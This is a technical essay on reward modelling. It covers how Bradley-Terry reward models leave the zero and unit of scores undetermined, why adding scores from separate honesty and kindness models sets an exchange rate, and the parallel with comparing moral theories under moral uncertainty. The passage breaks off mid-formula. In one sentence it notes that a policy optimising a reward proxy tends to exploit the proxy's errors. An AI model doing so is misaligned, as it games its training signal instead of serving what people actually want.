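# Scale and Shift in Bradley-Terry Reward Models, and the Problem of Comparing Value Across Moral Theories

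## What reward models score, and why adding their scores compares moral theories

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to be higher for responses that people like better. Developers train language models to produce responses that score highly. They usually use one reward model for people's overall preferences, but they can also train several, each on judgments made under one moral principle such as honesty or kindness, and add up the scores. Adding them requires an exchange rate, such as how many points of kindness make up for the loss of one point of honesty. Moral philosophers face the same question when they ask how a person who is unsure which moral theory is right should weigh rival theories against each other. They call this difficulty the problem of intertheoretic comparison.

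### From judgments to scores

Reward models became widely used through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the technique into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect preference data by having people pick the better of two completions (responses to the same prompt), and they train the reward model on these choices. For InstructGPT, whose training method OpenAI followed for ChatGPT, this step used about 33,000 prompts. Finally, the language model writes new completions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring completions more likely.

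The raters in this procedure never write down a score. They only choose, so some rule has to connect choices with numbers, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every item i has a hidden strength pᵢ greater than zero, and that a judge picks item i over item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If each strength is the exponential of a score, p = eʳ, the formula turns into

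P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two completions, r(x, y) is the score of completion y, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two completions with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A completion that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of winning, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance.

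A reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the chosen completion and y_r the rejected one. This expression depends only on the difference between the two scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Because this constant, called a shift, is arbitrary, a score of zero has no special meaning, and a completion that scores −4 may be excellent.

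The scale, or size of the unit, does affect the predictions. Tripling all the scores, for example, turns a 95% preference into one of 99.99%. But raters with the same views about what is kind or honest could produce the same change by choosing more consistently.

The language model under training goes by the name of policy, written π, because for each prompt it defines a probability for every possible completion. In the last step developers look for the policy that maximizes

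E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

the average score of the policy's completions minus a charge, the KL penalty, for moving away from the starting distribution π_ref. The number β sets the size of the charge. Developers include it because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy that chases the proxy without restraint tends to exploit its errors. A shift in the scores for one prompt raises the first term equally for every policy and so has no effect on which policy is best. Doubling all the scores does have an effect, the same one as halving β.

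### Several principles, one total

Suppose that developers ask one group of raters which of two completions is more honest, ask another group which is kinder, and train a reward model on each set of answers. These are principle-specific reward models. The policy still has to have a single target, and the simplest way to get one is a weighted sum,

R(x, y) = w_h · r_h(x, y) + w_k · r_k(x, y),

with one weight for honesty and one for kindness.

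Researchers already train on totals of this kind. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) describes language models that play the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Another language model scores the player's moral reasoning from 0 to 4, and the reward is the payoff from the game plus half that score.

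In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) trained one model for each of three families of moral theory: utilitarianism, which evaluates acts by the well-being they produce; deontology, which evaluates them by duties and rules; and virtue ethics, which focuses on character. The models produced different kinds of numbers. The utilitarian model returned an unconstrained scalar, the deontological model returned the probability that the act is permissible, and the virtue ethics model returned the positive or negative sentiment attached to the character trait that best matched the act. Takeshita and colleagues rescaled all three outputs before adding them, and it is hard to see what the sum would have meant otherwise.

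The difficulty remains even when the numbers look alike. In an invented example, a friend asks for an opinion on a weak first novel. Completion A tells the truth bluntly, B tells it tactfully, C praises the book and D declines to comment. Both reward models are Bradley-Terry models, each with a weight of 1 unless the table gives another value.

| Completion | Honesty | Kindness | Sum | Sum with kindness tripled | Minimum | Minimum with 10 added to kindness |
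|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, blunt truth | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B, tactful truth | 5 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 0.7 | 5 |
| C, praise | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| D, no comment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raters judging honesty would pick A over B about 73% of the time, and raters judging kindness would pick B over A about 67% of the time. A has the higher raw sum because it scores 1 point higher than B on honesty and only 0.7 points lower on kindness. Adding the scores treats one point of honesty as equal to one point of kindness. No rater made that comparison, since each judged completions only for honesty or only for kindness.

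If the kindness scores are three times as large, C comes first and the friend hears that the novel is good. The tactful truth, which is probably what most people would want from a friend, wins only when a point of kindness is worth between about 1.43 and 2.17 points of honesty.

### Moral uncertainty and expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, begin with Alice, who has £20. She can spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She may know every relevant fact about the nets and still not know what she ought to do, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. That is moral uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues describe it with two quantities. Alice has a credence in each moral theory, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Each theory in turn gives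 each option a choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing that option if the theory is true. Their default rule is to choose the option a with the highest expected choiceworthiness,

EC(a) = C(T₁) · CW₁(a) + C(T₂) · CW₂(a) + …,

an average of the theories' verdicts with the credences as weights. The formula has the same form as the sum of reward scores. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, take the step from one to the other explicitly: they write the reward for an artificial agent as a credence-weighted sum of choiceworthiness.

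An alternative to averaging is to act on whichever theory is most credible. MacAskill and colleagues object that the advice then depends on how one counts theories. In their example, Sophie has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a non-consequentialist view, so she follows utilitarianism. She then learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions and gives each 30%. The non-consequentialist view is now the most credible, so she has to do the opposite, even though both versions of utilitarianism agree about what she should do.

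A second alternative is to take the option most likely to be permissible. This avoids the counting problem but ignores how much is at stake. In another case from MacAskill and colleagues, Susan is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters morally. One option is fine if their welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, a second is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong either way. Susan can be certain that the third option is wrong, so both alternatives rule it out. MacAskill and colleagues think she should take it as a hedge.

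They also argue from how people treat other kinds of doubt. The thousandth digit of π is fixed by necessity, but someone who has not worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7. Similarly, someone may wonder whether a chicken is a person in the morally relevant sense without knowing whether her doubt is about the facts about chickens or about the moral standard. It would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding what to eat.

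These arguments seem fairly strong against the two alternatives, but they give less support to the assumption of a common unit. Susan's third option is a good hedge only if "slightly wrong" on one view is small compared with "extremely wrong" on the other, which is already a comparison across theories. Some philosophers dismiss the example because they think such comparisons are impossible. MacAskill and colleagues therefore apply the rule in its plain form only where the theories have interval scales and are unit-comparable. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, ratios between differences are meaningful, and multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant and adding another constant doesn't change what they represent. Theories are unit-comparable if it makes sense to say that the difference between two options on one theory is k times as great as the difference between two options on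 another.

Without the second property, the expected value depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Ecoffet and Lehman give the example of two theories, one with choiceworthiness in "utils" and the other in "micro-utils". The second theory's numbers are a million times larger for the same amount of value, so they dominate the average.

MacAskill and colleagues also let a "theory" stand for a particular moral consideration, so honesty and kindness can each count as one. But someone may be quite certain that both matter, and then the weights express importance rather than doubt. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) treats multiple reward functions in a similar way, as different moral reasons for an action or different respects in which it can be good. In *Accounting for Context* (2025), Szabo and Modgil offer a third reading, in which a credence represents the share of a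 population that endorses a theory. Depending on the reading, a developer should look for the weights in a philosopher's degrees of belief, in a judgment of importance, or in a survey. The exchange rate remains under every reading, because the sum always sets a difference in one score against a difference in another.

### What a sum and a minimum require

Economists studying how to combine many people's welfare into one ranking worked out which comparisons each rule for doing so depends on. Their results carry over to moral principles because, as d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) observe in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, the same formal apparatus can be reinterpreted as decision theory with multiple objectives, with principles in place of people. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, develops the central idea that a condition on a rule can limit the information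 the rule may use. For example, if rescaling someone's welfare numbers changes nothing real, it should not change the ranking.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines the two relevant comparisons. A level comparison is a claim that one person's welfare in one situation is at least as great as another person's in another situation. A unit comparison gives the ratio of one person's gain from a change to another person's gain from a change.

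Ranking responses to one prompt by their summed scores requires the reward models to share a unit but not a zero point. Adding 10 to every kindness score in the example changes the totals to 16, 15.7, 13 and 10 but leaves their order the same. Changing the relative scale can change the order, as tripling the kindness scores did. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) makes the same observation about people with different reward functions. Doubling one person's rewards leaves that person's best policy unchanged but may change which policy maximizes the sum.

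A developer might instead choose the completion whose lowest score is highest, so that no principle does very badly. On the raw scores, B comes first with a minimum of 0.7, against 0 for the others. Adding 10 to every kindness score puts A first with a minimum of 6, although the kindness model's predictions do not change. Finding the minimum requires comparing the levels of scores from different models, which is meaningless if each model's scores can be shifted separately. Separate rescaling can matter too. Dividing the raised kindness scores by 3 puts B first again, with a minimum of about 3.6 against 3.3 for A.

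*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda et al., 2025) states the general result for engineers who add up costs. It imposes two conditions on a ranking of outcomes. If every party is better off under x than under y, then x must rank higher, and the order of x and y must depend only on how the parties fare under those two. If only units are comparable across parties, the ranking must use a weighted sum. If only levels are comparable, it must use the worst-case rule, given a further mild condition of equity. If each party's numbers have their own zero and unit, with no comparison across parties, the only rule that meets both conditions is a degenerate one that follows a single party and ignores everyone else. This last case describes two reward models if nothing ties them together except their separate training data.

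### Weight times scale

Let someone replace the kindness scores r_k with a · r_k + b, where a is positive. The kindness term of the sum becomes

w_k · (a · r_k + b) = (w_k · a) · r_k + w_k · b.

The last part is the same for every completion of the prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The rest depends on the weight and the scale only through their product, w_k · a, so tripling the weight has the same effect on the ranking as tripling the scores.

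In the example, weights of 0.25 for honesty and 0.75 for kindness give totals of 1.5, 1.775, 2.25 and 0 on the raw scores. Equal weights of 0.5 with tripled kindness scores give 3, 3.55, 4.5 and 0, which are the first totals doubled. Praise scores highest both times. One developer may describe the system as three times more confident in kindness than in honesty and the other may describe it as evenly divided, but no one could tell the two systems apart by how they rank the completions. A weight therefore cannot represent a degree of belief, importance or popular support until someone has fixed a normalization, a rule that picks the unit of each set of scores. This applies even to equal weights, because their effect depends on the scales of the scores they multiply.

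*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, for example, gives a moral reasoning score from 0 to 4 a weight of 0.5, so moral reasoning can add at most 2 points to the game payoff. If the judge had marked out of 100, the same weight would have let it add up to 50. Takeshita and colleagues gave their three theories equal credence, citing a survey in which 32% of philosophers favoured consequentialism (the family to which utilitarianism belongs), 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics. How much these credences affect the total depends on how the theories' scores were first rescaled.

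One of Ecoffet and Lehman's methods amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from a tiny constant, the weight of theory i is Cᵢ/σᵢ, its credence divided by the typical spread of its values (here σᵢ is a standard deviation, unrelated to the logistic function). The credence measures how strongly we believe the theory, while dividing by the spread chooses a unit for its values. The credences don't determine whether that unit is the right one.

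Many developers will never think of their weights as credences and will just adjust them until the policy's replies look right. The weights still set an exchange rate between honesty and kindness, because each weight multiplies a model's scores. That rate holds only for the reward models the developers tuned it on. If someone retrains the kindness model and its scores double, the old weight makes each difference in kindness count for twice as much honesty.

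## What can be proved about the zero and the unit

If a developer trains the kindness model twice on the same comparisons, the two sets of scores may differ in their zero, their unit or both. More data would remove some of these differences but not all, because many sets of scores predict exactly the same choices. Statisticians say that data identify a quantity if unlimited data would fix its value. Pairwise comparisons do not identify the zero of a reward model, and they identify the unit only given an assumption about how noisily people choose.

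### One free constant for every prompt

Let C(x) be any function of the prompt alone, and add it to the scores to get r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x). For any two completions of the same prompt,

σ(r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) + C(x) − r(x, y₂) − C(x)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Every predicted preference stays the same, so comparisons within prompts cannot distinguish r from r′. Lambert observes that one constant can be added to all the scores, which is the special case where C(x) is the same for every prompt.

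The converse also holds. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so two reward functions that predict the same probability for a pair must give that pair the same score difference. Rearranging the two equal differences gives

r′(x, y₁) − r(x, y₁) = r′(x, y₂) − r(x, y₂),

which means that r′ exceeds r by the same amount for both completions. If comparisons link all the completions of a prompt, one constant per prompt is the only freedom left. If raters compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two pairs, each pair has a constant of its own.

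InstructGPT's preference data has 33,000 prompts, so it leaves 33,000 free constants. A reward model is a single network, so in practice it will tend to give similar prompts similar constants, but nothing in its training loss corrects them. An honesty model could score a careful answer to a medical question at −2 and a lie about a novel at +3 and still predict every comparison perfectly. A developer who discards all completions with scores below zero, or uses average scores to find the prompts the policy handles badly, relies on information the raters never gave.

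Raters could supply some of the missing information by comparing completions of different prompts. If enough of these comparisons link the prompts together, the constants for all the prompts must be equal, which leaves one constant for the whole model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue for such comparisons on statistical grounds and see no inherent advantage in comparing only completions of the same prompt. Even with a single constant, the zero of honesty would still be unrelated to the zero of kindness.

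### What the policy inherits

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. This sorts all reward functions into classes. They prove that the members of a class predict the same preferences and also lead to the same best policy under a KL penalty. The second result follows from a formula for that policy,

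π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all completions and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding C(x) to the scores multiplies the numerator by exp(C(x)/β). It multiplies every term of Z(x) by the same factor, so the factor cancels.

A change of scale does not cancel. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β, because both turn exp(r/β) into exp(2r/β). Suppose two completions start out equally likely and their scores differ by 2 points. With β = 1, the best policy makes the higher-scoring one e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other, and doubling the scores raises this ratio to e⁴ ≈ 55.

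Direct preference optimization, the method that Rafailov and colleagues derive from the formula, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so dropping it gives another member of the same class. The method always uses that member, which in effect sets the zero. A completion scores 0 if the best policy gives it the same probability as the starting policy did.

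This zero has a clear meaning, but it is not a fact about honesty, because it depends on β and the starting policy. In the example of the weak first novel, the honesty scores were 6 for the blunt truth, 5 for the tactful truth, and 0 for praise and for no comment. If the starting policy makes all four equally likely and β is 1, the method's scores are 1.07, 0.07, −4.93 and −4.93. If β is 10, they are 2.87, 1.87, −3.13 and −3.13. The tactful truth is barely above zero when β is 1 and well above it when β is 10, though no rater has changed a judgment.

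For a single reward model, the free scale is a small nuisance. Developers have to choose β anyway, and by trying several values they correct for the scale without having to know it. With two reward models, the best policy is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp((w_h · r_h(x, y) + w_k · r_k(x, y))/β).

Adjusting β can undo a change of scale that affects both models equally, but not one that affects only the kindness model. In general, n reward models have n scales and share one β, which leaves n − 1 exchange rates for someone to set.

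### A unit of noise

The Bradley-Terry formula seems to provide a unit, since a gap of one point always means a 73% preference. Where that unit comes from is easiest to see in the theory of discrete choice. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, trace reward learning back to this theory, which researchers first used to describe how people tell stimuli apart and how they choose between means of transport. In its random utility model, a person perceives each option's value with an error,

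u(y) = r(x, y) + ε(y),

and picks the option with the larger u. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the probability of picking y₁ over y₂ is exactly σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Multiplying both r and ε by a positive number c leaves every choice the same, because whichever u was larger is still larger. Choices can therefore show how large the differences in value are relative to the noise, but not how large they are in themselves. Sun and colleagues include the size of the noise explicitly. If v is the underlying value and b is the scale of the Gumbel noise, the probability becomes σ((v₁ − v₂)/b), and they note that the constant b can be absorbed into the values. The fitted score is then r = v/b. Developers who use the standard formula set b to 1, usually without thinking about it. The difference between two standard Gumbel errors has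 a standard deviation of π/√3 ≈ 1.81 (here π is the number), so one point of score is about 0.55 standard deviations of rater noise.

For two principles, the unweighted sum of scores is

r_h + r_k = v_h/b_h + v_k/b_k.

Using each principle's noise as its unit treats an amount b_h of honesty as worth the same as an amount b_k of kindness. This exchange rate is right only if one unit of noise represents the same amount of value under both principles. More comparisons of the same kind cannot test this, because equating an amount of honesty with an amount of kindness is already an intertheoretic comparison. Someone might argue that fairness requires counting each principle's noise unit equally, but that would be an ethical argument, not a finding about raters.

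The consequences can be odd. In an invented case, a user whose father has just died asks about his favourite film. Response A gives the right release year but is curt. Response B is gentle but gets the year wrong by one. Of the honesty raters 99% choose A, and of the kindness raters 75% choose B. The fitted gaps are

log(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6 for honesty and log(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1 for kindness,

so with equal weights A wins by 3.5 points. If the error concerned the dose of a heart drug instead of the date of a film, 99% of honesty raters might again choose A, and the gap would again be 4.6. The number reflects how reliably people can tell which response is more honest. A trivial error can be very easy to spot, and a serious unkindness can be hard to agree on.

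The source of the noise is also unclear. In the derivation by Sun and colleagues, each annotator has a fixed, personally biased view of every completion, and choices look random only because different annotators judge different pairs. They add that the same formula follows if the randomness lies elsewhere. An agreement rate of 75% may mean that three quarters of people firmly prefer B, or that everybody wavers and chooses B three times out of four. The unit of kindness measures the spread of opinion about kindness in the first case, and the typical size of the random error in a person's judgment in the second. I see no reason why either should track how much kindness matters.

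Carelessness also changes the scores. If the honesty raters pick at random on one comparison in ten, their agreement falls from 99% to 94.1% and the gap from 4.6 to 2.8. The same lapses among the kindness raters would lower their agreement from 75% to 72.5% and the gap only from 1.1 to 0.97. Inattention therefore differs from a change of unit, because it shrinks large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones.

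Even the ratio of the two gaps depends on the assumed shape of the noise. Sun and colleagues describe the main alternative, Thurstone's model, in which the noise is Gaussian. If the difference between the errors has a standard deviation of 1, agreement rates of 99% and 75% give gaps of 2.3 and 0.67. Honesty then counts 3.4 times as much as kindness, instead of 4.2 times.

### Why noise is informative

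*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that more reliable raters give a worse scale in one respect. The paper covers agents that move through a series of states and collect a reward at each step. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted. For several kinds of data, the paper works out which changes to the rewards would be undetectable even with unlimited data. Leaving aside steps that can never occur, the results for comparisons are as follows.

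| Data | What stays free |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments, with a known noise level | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, with a known noise level | One constant added to every return, and changes that move reward between steps without altering the differences between returns |
| Noiseless comparisons of trajectory fragments | Always the unit; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
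| Preferences between lotteries over complete trajectories | The zero and the unit of the returns, and the same movements of reward between steps |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two scores are. If a rater picks the kinder of two completions 55% of the time, the gap between their scores is smaller than if the rater picks it 95% of the time. A rater who never errs picks the kinder completion however small the gap, and so reveals only the order. If kindness raters never made mistakes, scores of 0, 0.7 and 3 for the blunt truth, the tactful truth and praise would fit their choices no better than 0, 2.9 and 3.

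Skalse and colleagues stress how much this depends on the exact form of the noise. They assume that the chance of an error falls with the difference in return according to the logistic formula, and many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of differences in this way. The noise level must also be known, because otherwise the argument about multiplying values and noise by c applies and the unit is again arbitrary.

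In the first row, even the zero is fixed, because the fragments include an empty one, whose return is zero by definition. Completions have no natural zero, but a developer can supply a labelled threshold to serve as one. Zeng and colleagues state the corresponding result for reward models, which is that the best-fitting reward is unique once the reward of a reference action is known. Their formula sets the noise to its standard size, so this result assumes the unit.

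The second row leaves a single constant because raters compare trajectories that begin in different states, which is like comparing completions of different prompts. If they compared only trajectories that begin in the same state, the proof about C(x) would apply and each starting state would have its own constant.

The row on lotteries shows another source of information about the size of differences, besides noise. Suppose a kindness rater has no preference between the tactful truth for certain and a gamble with a 23% chance of praise and a 77% chance of the blunt truth. Then the tactful truth lies 23% of the way from the blunt truth to praise, whatever the noise. With such questions, the estimated differences would no longer depend on carelessness or on the assumed noise curve, at least for raters who handle gambles consistently. The exchange rate with honesty would still be undetermined,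 since tripling all three scores leaves the 23% unchanged.

### When raters always agree

With raters who never disagree, the usual training procedure does not settle on a scale at all. Let d be the score gap between two completions and p the share of raters who choose the first. The average loss for this pair is

−p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d),

which is smallest at d = log(p/(1 − p)). As p approaches 1, this gap grows without limit. At p = 1 the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which keeps falling as d increases: 0.049 at d = 3, 0.0067 at d = 5 and 0.000045 at d = 10. It never reaches its lower limit of zero, so no finite gap fits best.

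The same happens with a whole dataset. If a set of scores puts every training pair in the right order, doubling all of them lowers the loss on every pair, and doubling them again lowers it further. The scores that come out depend on when training stops. In the simplest case, where d starts at 0 and grows at a rate equal to the slope of the loss, it satisfies

d + eᵈ = 1 + t

after training time t. The gap is 2.2 at t = 10, 4.6 at t = 100 and 6.9 at t = 1,000, so each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3 points. A penalty on large scores does produce a finite answer, but the size of the penalty then determines it. Adding (λ/2) · d² to the loss gives a gap of 3.4 if λ is 0.01 and 5.2 if λ is 0.001.

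Raters can all choose the same option even when each had some chance of choosing the other. Ten raters who each have a 90% chance of choosing A will all choose A about 35% of the time. The fitted gap is then infinite, although the true gap is 2.2.

The problem is extreme in ordinary preference data. Sun and colleagues contrast such data with the chatbot arena, a public ranking in which people compare the replies of competing language models. The arena's 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model, and agreement rates could be measured directly. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each completion appears in only one comparison, so each pair has a single vote, which is unanimous by definition. A network flexible enough to reproduce every label would then have no best scale.

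This normally doesn't happen because networks give similar completions similar scores, so conflicting votes on similar pairs limit the gaps between scores. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the smoothness of the true preferences and the design of the network, the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones as data accumulate. With finite data, however, the network's design, the penalty and the stopping time all affect how far the scores spread.

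This matters when scores are added together because principles probably differ in how often they produce unanimity. Questions of honesty often depend on a checkable fact, such as a date or a dose, while questions of kindness are more often disputed. In the simple case above, extending the training of both models from t = 100 to t = 1,000 would raise a unanimous honesty gap from 4.6 to 6.9. A kindness gap based on 75% agreement would stay at about 1.1, so the longer training would give honesty 50% more weight relative to kindness.

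### When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong

The proofs so far assume that some set of scores reproduces the raters' choice probabilities exactly, but real preferences may not fit any set of scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that in that case the best-fitting scores depend on which completions the raters saw.

The proof starts by setting the derivative of the training objective to zero. Let π be the distribution from which both completions of each pair are drawn. At the best fit, each completion's predicted rate of winning against a random opponent from π equals its actual rate. The fit need not match the win rate for any individual pair. Suppose it mispredicts how often y beats y′. Making y′ more common under π gives that pair more influence on y's average. The old scores no longer match the new average, so at least one score difference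 has to change.

The effect can be as large as a change of unit. Suppose that raters prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each with a probability of 75%. The Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce this, because a 75% preference means a gap of 1.1, and two such gaps add up to 2.2, which implies a 90% preference for A over C. If B makes up nearly all the sampled completions, the fit depends mostly on the comparisons with B and puts A 2.2 points above C. If all three are equally common, the gap is about 1.5. If B is very rare, the gap is 1.1, half as large as in the first case, even though the raters' judgments are the same.

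The order of the scores can also change with how common each completion is in the data. Munos and colleagues describe three raters who rank three completions as y₃ > y₁ > y₂, y₂ > y₃ > y₁, and y₁ > y₂ > y₃. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁. If all the completions are equally common, they get equal scores. If y₁ is twice as common as each of the others, y₃ scores about 0.17 points above y₁ and y₂ about 0.17 points below it, because y₃ tends to beat y₁, the most common opponent, and y₂ tends to lose to it.

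A developer who trains the honesty model on one language model's completions and the kindness model on another's may therefore get different exchange rates than if both had been trained on the same completions. New comparisons collected after the policy has improved can also change the rates.

Disagreement between raters is one common reason why the Bradley-Terry model fails. Even if each person follows the model, a mixture of people generally does not. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, examine what the standard fit recovers in this case, taking the average of everyone's utility as the goal. In their example, one of two options has utility 0 for everybody, while the other has utility 1 for 70% of people and −10 for the remaining 30%. The first group chooses the second option 73% of the time and the other group almost never does, so people choose it 51.2% of the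 time overall. The standard fit therefore gives it a score of about +0.05, although its average utility is −2.3.

Aouad and colleagues show that the fit recovers the direction of a weighted average of people's utilities when those utilities are linear in a completion's features and the feature differences are Gaussian. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over all pairs, where p is the probability that this person chooses the first completion. Confident raters get less weight, since p(1 − p) on a single pair is 0.25 for someone who is undecided and 0.0099 for someone who is 99% sure. With Gaussian data, a person's weight falls in proportion to the growth of their utilities, so their influence levels off. The result therefore does not support the further claim by Aouad and colleagues that the influence of the most confident raters shrinks to nothing.

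Their remedy, the sign estimator, replaces the logistic loss with a count of wrongly predicted choices. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, people choose the option with the higher average utility more than half the time, so ranking that option higher gives fewer wrong predictions. Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's replies to some 500 survey questions. A language model judged about 44,000 pairs of answers in the role of each persona. The sign estimator cut disagreement with the average preference from about 12% to 8%, even though the personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption.

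This does improve the order, though the test used simulated people. It does not help in the 70/30 example, where the utilities are far from symmetric and the sign estimator would also favour the option that people choose 51.2% of the time. It also provides no unit, because multiplying all the scores by a positive number leaves every predicted choice, and so the count of errors, unchanged. For linear utilities, Aouad and colleagues report only a direction, scaled to length 1. They point out that this is enough to determine the range of policies a developer can reach by varying β. That is true for a single reward, but it does not show how to add an honesty direction to a kindness direction.

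The goal of average utility also assumes a common unit. Aouad and colleagues assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy, so they treat the people whose choices vary least as those who care most. But someone may choose consistently because they read carefully or have simple tastes. The problem of comparing two principles therefore arises even between two raters who judge the same principle.

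### Scores that need no zero

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, propose to avoid choosing a zero altogether. They focus mainly on long chains of reasoning, where raters may compare unfinished solutions. In that setting, the free shift can depend on every intermediate point as well as on the prompt, and the free terms do not simply cancel, because a reward at one step affects the value of earlier steps. They add that although a shift has no effect on the best policy in theory, it can influence what a model learns from limited data.

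They replace reward with regret, the difference between the value of the best policy at some point and the value of the step actually taken:

regret = V*(context) − Q(context, step).

Here V* is the expected total reward under the best policy, minus the KL penalties. Q is the corresponding total for taking the given step and then continuing with the policy that produced the data. Adding a constant that depends only on the context changes both terms equally, so it cancels. Kim and colleagues prove that regret is the same for every reward function that leads to the same best policy at a given KL coefficient. They argue that regret also fits human judgment better, because people assess a partial solution by how it is likely to turn out and by what alternatives were available.

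A 4-billion-parameter language model trained on overall preferences with their method won 55% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge, after a correction for length. With direct preference optimization, it won 33%. These tests used a single preference signal, so they give no evidence about adding several.

For a single completion with no intermediate steps, the best policy's value is β · log Z(x), and regret becomes

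β · log Z(x) − r(x, y) = −β · log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)).

This is the score from direct preference optimization with its sign reversed. In the example of the novel, with β = 1, the blunt truth has an honesty regret of −1.07 and praise has one of 4.93. The first value is negative because the benchmark includes the KL penalty, which puts it below the score of the best completion. No one has to choose a zero by hand, but the benchmark still depends on β and the starting policy.

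Kim and colleagues describe their framework as free of any commitment to a reward scale, but they prove invariance only under shifts, which leaves the unit undetermined. Doubling both the rewards and the KL coefficient leaves the best policy unchanged but doubles every regret. When developers fit regrets to human choices through the logistic function, the unit is again the size of the raters' noise. Adding an honesty regret to a kindness regret therefore requires the same exchange rate as adding an honesty reward to a kindness reward.

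Kim and colleagues also discuss the common practice of subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation s. In the formula for the best policy, dividing the rewards by s has the same effect as multiplying the KL coefficient β by s, since exp((r/s)/β) = exp(r/(s · β)). Kim and colleagues instead equate it with dividing the coefficient by s. With one reward, dividing by s only changes how far the policy moves from its starting point. With two rewards that each have their own s, it changes how much lost honesty a point of kindness can make up for.

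## Measurements of how scores differ between trained reward models

Two trained reward models can differ in their zero, in their unit, or in how they rank completions. Models with different zeros or units can still agree about which completion is better. Raw scores mix all three differences, so researchers have to separate them before they can learn anything about exchange rates.

### Models that differ only in their random seeds

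Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models differ by chance alone. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which controls the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each language model, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 per task and size. Two of the tasks used pairwise preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between an assistant's replies.

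On new comparisons of the same kind, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest averaged 71.4% on summaries and 69.2% on replies, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 completions, their top choices differed more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. This is evidence only about ranking, because shifting or rescaling a model's scores doesn't change which completion scores highest. If a developer retrains an honesty model from a different starting point and its top choices change, normalizing its scores will not restore the old ones.

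Eisenstein and colleagues also combined several models by taking, for example, the median or minimum of their scores. For this the zero matters. Suppose that five models have free constants of −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 for a prompt and otherwise differ by only a few points. The minimum is then always the first model's score and the median always the third's, regardless of how the other models rank the completions. To prevent this, they added a penalty to the training loss,

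η · E[(r(x, y_c) + r(x, y_r))²],

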